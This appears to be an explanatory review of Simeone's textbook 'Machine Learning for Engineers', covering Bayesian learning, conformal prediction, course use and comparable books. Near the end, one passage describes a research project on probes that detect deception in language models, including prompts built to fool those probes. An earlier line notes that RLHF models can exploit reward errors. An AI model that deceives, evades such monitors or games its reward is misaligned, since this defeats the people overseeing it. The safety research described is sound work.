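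In active learning, the engineer collects data where the plausible models disagree most. Cohen, Park and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Reliable and Efficient AI-Based Demodulation* to choose which channel conditions to simulate when training a receiver to adapt quickly to new channels. The receiver needed significantly fewer simulated transmissions to reach a given loss.

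The claim about detecting unfamiliar inputs holds only if the models disagree on those inputs. Suppose the spam filter's training emails contain at most ten suspicious words each, and a new email contains a hundred. The filter's two plausible settings give σ(98) and σ(48), which are both almost exactly 1. The Bayesian average therefore gives a nearly certain prediction for an email unlike any in the training data. A more flexible model class might produce disagreement there, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee it.

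An engineer can choose between models without validation data by comparing their *marginal likelihoods*. A model's marginal likelihood is the probability it gives to the training data, averaged over its prior. Suppose three tosses of a coin give heads, heads and tails. A model that fixes the probability of heads, θ, at 0.5 gives this sequence a probability of 0.125. A flexible model with a uniform prior on θ gives it 0.083, because it spreads its prior over many values of θ. The marginal likelihood therefore favors the simpler model, whereas maximum likelihood would favor the flexible one, whose best fit of θ = 2/3 gives 0.148. But the comparison depends heavily on the prior. With a prior concentrated near 2/3, the flexible model would have the higher marginal likelihood. The engineer avoids using validation data but has to rely more on assumptions.

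### When the model is wrong

The Bayesian predictor is optimal in the sense that no other predictor has a lower expected log-loss if the parameters are drawn from the prior and the data are then drawn from the model with those parameters. Under the same assumption, its predictions are also calibrated on average. For example, suppose a mint makes coins whose probability of heads is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Among coins that give three heads in three tosses, 80% of fourth tosses will be heads, as the Bayesian calculation predicts. If the mint makes only fair coins, the figure is 50%, and the prediction of 0.8 is overconfident.

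Enough tosses would correct the bad prior, but no amount of data can correct a model class that excludes the true distribution. *Learning under Model Misspecification* (Masegosa, 2019) gives an example in which the outcomes follow a straight line plus noise with a variance of 5, but the model assumes a variance of 1. The model's 90% intervals extend about 1.65 on either side of the line. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.24, so the intervals contain only about 54% of outcomes. More data would make the estimate of the line more precise but would not widen the intervals.

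Simeone's fourth reason for Bayesian learning applies even when the model is wrong, since PAC Bayes bounds do not require a correct model. The posterior minimizes an upper bound on the average population loss of a single model drawn at random from it, but the engineer uses the averaged prediction, whose loss can be very different. If the outcome is 1 and two models give it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, their average log-loss is 2.31, while the averaged prediction of 0.5 has a log-loss of 0.69. Minimizing the bound therefore does not reward disagreement between models that improves the averaged prediction. Bounds of this type also assume that the loss has a maximum, which the ordinary log-loss does not.

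Masegosa derived tighter bounds that do reward disagreement. In one experiment with 10,000 training examples, ordinary variational learning achieved a test log-likelihood of −50.15 (higher is better), barely above the −50.44 of a single MAP model. Two versions based on the new bounds reached −36.60 and −25.23. Bayesian averaging can thus bring almost no benefit when the model is wrong, and a different training objective may recover much of the lost performance.

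Simeone's own remedy, in a short section near the end of the chapter, is *generalized Bayesian learning*. It replaces the posterior with

q(θ) proportional to p(θ) × exp(−λ × N × training loss),

where N is the number of examples. With λ = 1 and the log-loss, this is the ordinary posterior. The engineer can lower λ to trust the data less, or choose a loss that gives less weight to outliers. The formula results from minimizing the free energy with the training loss in place of the exact log-loss. Replacing the KL term in the free energy with another divergence changes how strongly the result depends on the prior, which helps when the prior is poor.

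In the straight-line example, λ = 1/5 gives the same posterior over lines as the correct noise variance. But the model still assumes a noise variance of 1 when it predicts new outcomes, so its intervals remain far too narrow. Generalized Bayesian learning can therefore correct the uncertainty about parameters and still leave the predictions overconfident. The engineer also has to choose λ and the loss, usually by validation, which loses one of the advantages Simeone lists. Cohen and colleagues (2022) note that these robust methods have no formal guarantee of calibration when the model is misspecified.

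Simeone and Romano find the same objective in training language models on human feedback, where the pretrained model replaces the prior and a learned reward replaces the negative loss. The KL term limits how far training can move the model toward answers that exploit errors in the reward.

### Approximating the posterior

The posterior can be computed exactly for the coin but not for a neural network. Simeone covers three main families of approximation, which trade accuracy against computation in different ways.

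The *Laplace approximation* usually requires the least computation. The engineer trains a single model as usual, by MAP learning, then fits a Gaussian distribution around its parameters, using the curvature of the loss to set the width. For a network with a million parameters, the full table of curvatures has a trillion entries, so Simeone also presents simplifications. The approximation is good when the posterior has one roughly symmetrical peak. But for a coin with eight heads in ten tosses and a uniform prior, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.75, while the Laplace approximation is centered on 0.80 and puts about 6% of its probability on values above 1, which are impossible.

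*Monte Carlo sampling* can approximate the exact posterior as closely as the available computation allows. Langevin sampling, for example, adds random noise to each step of gradient descent, so that the parameters keep moving among plausible settings instead of converging to one. The engineer discards the early settings and keeps some of the later ones as an ensemble. The method becomes exact in the limit of many very small steps. In practice, it can take a long time to move between distant groups of good settings, and the engineer must store and run every network in the ensemble. Cohen and colleagues (2022) used 20 networks in one experiment, so each prediction took about 20 times the computation of a single network.

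*Variational* methods, which minimize the free energy within a chosen family of distributions, lie between these two in the computation they require. A common family gives each parameter its own mean and variance, which only doubles the number of quantities to train, but it ignores correlations and tends to underestimate uncertainty. If two parameters have a Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.9, this approximation gives each of them a standard deviation only 44% as large as the true one. Longer training does not remove this error, because it comes from the chosen family.

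Simeone and Romano review a newer method, the *prior-fitted network*, which moves the computation to an earlier stage. Engineers train a transformer once on a large collection of artificial data sets drawn from the prior. Given a new data set, the transformer outputs approximate Bayesian predictions in a single pass. These predictions still depend on that prior.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't require a correct model. The book's index lists it once, for page 494, where the chapter's reading suggestions and problems begin. Conformal prediction has since become central to Simeone's research.

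The engineer trains a model and holds out some labeled examples, say 99. For each one, the engineer computes a score that measures how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true answer, and then sorts the scores in increasing order. For an error rate of α and m held-out examples, the threshold is the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up. With α = 0.1 and m = 99, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the *prediction set* contains every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

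If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. For the radio with four channels, the probabilities 90%, 2%, 5% and 3% give a set containing only the first channel. The probabilities 30%, 20%, 25% and 25% give a set containing all four, so the engineer can see that the model cannot narrow down the choice.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new example is of the same kind as the 99 held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the true answer. This holds however bad the model is, but a bad model leads to larger sets. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) emphasizes this point when it distinguishes guaranteed coverage from informative predictions. With fewer than nine held-out examples, the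 set must include every possible answer to guarantee 90% coverage.

The argument requires the examples to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one population distribution satisfy this, but data from a radio channel that changes over time may not. Simeone and Romano give a bound for such cases. If the distribution of each held-out example differs from that of the new one by at most 0.02 in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), coverage is still at least 86%. Giving more weight to recent examples can reduce the loss of coverage.

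Coverage is also an average over cases. If 90% of inputs are easy and their sets contain the truth 95% of the time, a 90% guarantee holds even if the sets for the other 10% contain it only 45% of the time. In a medical system, those hard cases could all be patients from one group. Researchers have proved that no method can guarantee coverage for every input without strong assumptions about the data. Coverage is also averaged over possible held-out samples. With 99 scores, the actual coverage for a given sample typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Simeone and Romano suggest 100 to 1,000 held-out examples for a 10% error rate.

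Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested the method on three radio problems, with a coverage target of 90%. In one, a network trained on a data set of 4,800 examples had to identify which of 24 modulation schemes had produced a signal. Naive sets, formed by adding the most probable schemes until their probabilities totaled 90%, missed the target on average over 32 runs, and their coverage varied widely. All the conformal methods met the target on average, and their coverage varied less. A cross-validation version that trained six networks gave smaller sets than splitting the data once, although its theoretical guarantee is only about 80% coverage.

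A smaller test involved identifying which of eight symbols a faulty transmitter had sent. With few examples, naive sets fell short of the 90% target whether the network was frequentist or Bayesian. Conformal sets reached the target with both, and were generally smaller with the Bayesian network. This is good evidence for combining the two methods, using Bayesian averaging to improve the probabilities and conformal prediction to guarantee coverage.

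The remaining problem was to predict the strength of a received signal over time, where exchangeability is doubtful. Cohen and colleagues used an online version that widens its intervals after every miss and narrows them slightly after every hit. At a 90% target, one miss widens the intervals as much as nine hits narrow them, so the long-run error rate settles at 10% for any sequence of data. On two sets of real measurements, the method reached 90% coverage with intervals about 8% wider than those of a naive predictor that fell short of that target. The guarantee applies only to the long run, so errors can still cluster when conditions change suddenly.

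### Language models

Simeone's recent work applies similar guarantees to language models. In *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) consider an engineer who wants to shrink Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, by storing its parameters with fewer bits. The engineer wants the smallest version whose performance on trivia questions drops by no more than 10%, with at most a 10% chance of wrongly approving a version. The engineer has 150 questions with human answers, and can get more labels cheaply by having a larger language model act as judge.

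The method treats the decision to approve a version as a betting game. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets, question by question, that the average loss is below 0.1. The tester approves the version only when the money reaches ten units. If the average loss is above 0.1, the expected amount of money never exceeds the starting unit, so the chance of ever reaching ten units is at most one in ten.

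In 500 runs, the usual comparison of average scores on the 150 questions led to some choices with a drop of more than 10%. Relying on the judge alone did too, and the excess grew as the judge got worse. The methods with guarantees stayed within the 10% limit. A poor judge can still waste human labels by adding noise, so Park and colleagues adjust how much the test relies on it. In a simulation, the weight on the judge's labels settled near 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, near 0.5 at 90%, and near zero at 70%. The guarantee covers average performance on questions like those in the test, so a compressed model could meet it and still fail badly on one rare topic.

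In October 2025, Simeone announced a project on verifying the safety of language models. According to King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025), Open Philanthropy gave £300,000 for the work, which Nicola Paoletti leads. The researchers plan to build on *probes*, simple algorithms that examine a language model's internal activations for signs of deception or other harmful behavior before it appears in the text. Ordinary probes output a single score, whereas the new ones would output a range that contains the true score with a chosen probability, even for prompts designed to fool them.

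The standard guarantee of conformal prediction does not apply to such prompts, because an attacker's inputs are not exchangeable with the held-out examples. The project therefore needs a stronger method than the one described above. It also needs held-out examples with known deception scores, and the guarantee can be no more meaningful than the procedure that assigns those scores.

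## How is the book taught, and how has it been received?

Simeone intended *Machine Learning for Engineers* for both classroom use and self-study, but the supporting material favors the classroom, since only instructors can get the solutions to the problems. The book also comes with lecture slides, and Simeone promises a list of errors on its website. Cambridge University Press mentions both free and restricted resources in its flyer for Simeone (2022) but doesn't say whether the slides are free. Anyone can read the preface, most of the opening chapter and the index online. The full book cost £54.99 in January 2024, in print or digital form.

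### Problems and code

Chapters 2 to 12 end with problems that mix derivations and programming tasks. Simeone marks the programming tasks with an asterisk and discusses both kinds in his tutorials. Except for one figure in Chapter 13, he programmed all the examples in MATLAB because he finds it easier for students with little programming experience. Students without a MATLAB license can use Python. Readers working alone can often check a program by running it, but they have no official solutions to compare with their derivations.

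A task of this size might be a single training step for the spam filter in the first section, with w = 1, b = −2, and a spam email containing three suspicious words. The filter gives the email a spam probability of 0.731, so the error is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. The slope of the log-loss with respect to w is the error times the number of suspicious words, or −0.807, and the slope with respect to b is the error itself. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves each parameter against its slope, to w = 1.081 and b = −1.973. The spam probability rises to 0.781, and the log-loss falls from 0.313 to 0.248.

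The calculation takes about five lines of code, and students who write them learn what a deep learning library does at every step, though not how to use one or what can go wrong when a model has a billion parameters instead of two. Readers who reproduce the printed examples will probably get slightly different numbers, because Simeone often rounds to two decimal places at each intermediate step.

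### The two courses

The course plans in the preface divide the book roughly in half between an undergraduate course and an advanced one. Undergraduates cover six chapters in full, the last of which ends on page 248, and the lecturer adds a selection from the 57 pages of Chapter 7. For the advanced course, the lecturer can choose from more than 300 pages. The publisher suggests one or two semesters.

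Chapters 13 and 14, on learning across tasks and across devices, contain no exercises, so anyone teaching the advanced course will have to write some. Simeone instead invites readers to reproduce the experiments in these chapters and search the literature for open questions, which suits a doctoral student better than a class with weekly homework.

### An informal style

Simeone calls his approach "narrative" and intuitive. He avoids the theorem-proof format, leaves out measure theory (the formal foundation of probability), and states some results without all their technical assumptions. Most engineers will benefit, because they can get from a simple example to a general formula without first learning notation for cases they may never meet.

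The narrative style is a disadvantage when a reader applies a result outside its original setting. For example, the proof of the sample-size formula in Chapter 8 relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which here requires independent examples and a loss that cannot exceed some maximum. A formal textbook puts such conditions in the theorem, where a reader who looks up the formula will see them, but in a narrative they may be several pages away.

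The reading suggestions involve a similar compromise. Simeone refers readers to textbooks and review papers and does not try to credit techniques to their inventors. Beginners get sources they can follow, but a student writing a thesis will have to look elsewhere to find out who first proposed a method and on what evidence.

### Deep learning as one model class

Simeone treats deep learning as one model class among several, giving about 20 pages of Chapter 6 to neural networks as classifiers and nearly 50 pages of Chapter 12 to Bayesian learning. The index lists convolutional networks (used mainly for images), recurrent networks (for sequences) and graph networks (for data about connected objects) all on page 242. Neural networks return in later chapters as parts of models that generate data.

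This approach lets students see a neural network classifier as an extension of the spam filter. The final layer is still a logistic regression, but the network learns that layer's inputs instead of using an engineer's counts of suspicious words. Both classifiers are trained with the same log-loss and gradient steps.

Much of the skill in deep learning lies in choosing an architecture, preparing data, and training at large scale. Simeone's small examples deliberately leave out scale. A student who has taken only this course could explain why a small network overfits, but would need to learn more to build a competitive image classifier.

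### Other textbooks

Christopher Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) is similar in outlook to Simeone's book and also derives methods from probability. It opens with the same example Simeone used in his 2018 monograph, fitting polynomials to a sine wave. Bishop covers graphical models in much more depth, giving them a full chapter. Simeone's book has a stronger link to information theory and covers subjects that emerged after 2006, such as generative adversarial networks and federated learning.

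*Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, takes the formal approach that Simeone avoids. They prove that a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable in the PAC sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Simeone covers the whole theory in about 20 pages. He calls their book excellent but thinks it may not be the natural choice for researchers who want intuition and applications more than detailed derivations. It is still the better choice for an engineer who needs to know exactly when a guarantee holds.

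Simeone's monograph can work well alongside the books by Bishop and by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. In spring 2022, a lecturer at NJIT assigned the monograph and paired every topic with chapters from one of the other two. Students read Bishop on classification, graphical models and approximate inference, and four chapters of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David on statistical learning.

Kevin Murphy's *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012) covers many more methods than Simeone's book in over 1,000 pages, and Simeone recommends it for details of techniques that he treats briefly. Murphy's two newer volumes, published in 2022 and 2023, include transformers and reinforcement learning. Lagoudakis (2024) assigns both, along with Bishop, in *Graduate Course on Machine Learning* at the Technical University of Crete.

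Sergios Theodoridis's *Machine Learning: A Bayesian and Optimization Perspective* (2015) is the closest competitor to Simeone's book, because Theodoridis also comes from signal processing. It has long treatments of adaptive filters, which update their estimates as each new measurement arrives. It also covers Kalman filters, which track moving objects, and hidden Markov models, which engineers long used for speech recognition. Simeone's index has no entry for any of the three, so an engineer working on tracking or speech will find more in Theodoridis. Simeone's book is a little over half as long and easier to read from beginning to end. The course *Machine Learning for Signal Processing* at Sapienza University of Rome uses Theodoridis as its main textbook.

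For practical deep learning, Simeone recommends *Dive into Deep Learning* (2020), a free online book by Aston Zhang, Zachary Lipton, Mu Li and Alexander Smola. Readers run code alongside the text, using the standard libraries and realistic data sets. It is a good companion to Simeone's book because the two overlap so little.

### Reviews, citations and use in courses

The 2022 textbook seems to have no published independent reviews. Its predecessor, a monograph also by Simeone, received attention that is easily mistaken for the textbook's. According to Simeone's news page, *MIT Technology Review* highlighted the monograph in September 2017, almost a year before its formal publication. NJIT's research site lists 94 Scopus citations for the monograph.

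There is also little evidence that courses use the book. The clearest case is an undergraduate course of the same name that Simeone taught at King's College London. EPFL in Switzerland and the University of Leicester also have courses called "Machine Learning for Engineers", but their descriptions do not mention his textbook.

Similar titles also make it harder to tell which courses use the book. Linköping University's *Reading list for Machine Learning, Basic Course, TDDE69, 2025* (2025) lists *Machine Learning: A First Course for Engineers and Scientists*, by Andreas Lindholm and three co-authors, which Cambridge University Press also published in 2022. Another course at Sapienza University of Rome recommends Simeone's introduction to quantum machine learning instead. The lack of evidence does not rule out that lecturers elsewhere teach from *Machine Learning for Engineers*, since they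 may not post a public syllabus.

### What has dated since 2022

The hardback came out in November 2022, 27 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The index lists three pages for attention but has no entry for transformers or language models, and no section title mentions them either. The index is incomplete, though. It also omits Gaussian processes, which Simeone covers in Chapter 12.

Attention is the central operation in a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. To process a word, the network compares a vector for that word with vectors for the words before it. Suppose the inner products with three earlier words are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function, which Simeone introduces in Chapter 6, turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network then uses these weights to average its information about the three words. Developers first train the model to predict the next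 word, using the log-loss.

A reader of the book knows about inner products, softmax, the log-loss and gradient-based training, but has to learn elsewhere how they fit together in a language model. Some courses for engineers now teach this. Novello's *Machine Learning Basics for Information and Communications Engineering*, for example, covers transformers and diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. Simeone's own research has also moved toward language models, and in October 2025 Simeone announced a project on verifying their safety.

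Simeone deliberately left out reinforcement learning, in which a system collects its own data by taking actions and adjusts its behavior to earn larger rewards. In Chapter 1, he describes it as closely related to control theory but too different from the other kinds of learning to include. Many engineers study control theory, so the book misses a natural way to introduce them to reinforcement learning. The omission is also odd because his two main examples of what large-scale computing has achieved, the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI's video game player, both learned by reinforcement.

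Reinforcement learning has since become important for language models too, such as in training on human feedback, which Simeone and Romano reviewed in 2025. The textbook includes one of its basic tools, the REINFORCE gradient, which uses sampled outcomes to estimate how to make good outcomes more likely. But Simeone presents it in Chapter 10 as a way to approximate probability distributions, so readers may not realize that it can also train a system to act. TU Delft's *EE4C12 Machine learning for Electrical Engineering*, an introductory master's course, lists reinforcement learning among its ten topics.

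In Chapter 1, Simeone also writes that the road to general AI "appears to be long" and leads beyond machine learning. He associates logic and deduction with an older kind of AI, which programmers built from handwritten facts and rules. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Machine learning had thus produced systems that could carry out long deductions, so Simeone's distinction between learning and logic no longer holds.
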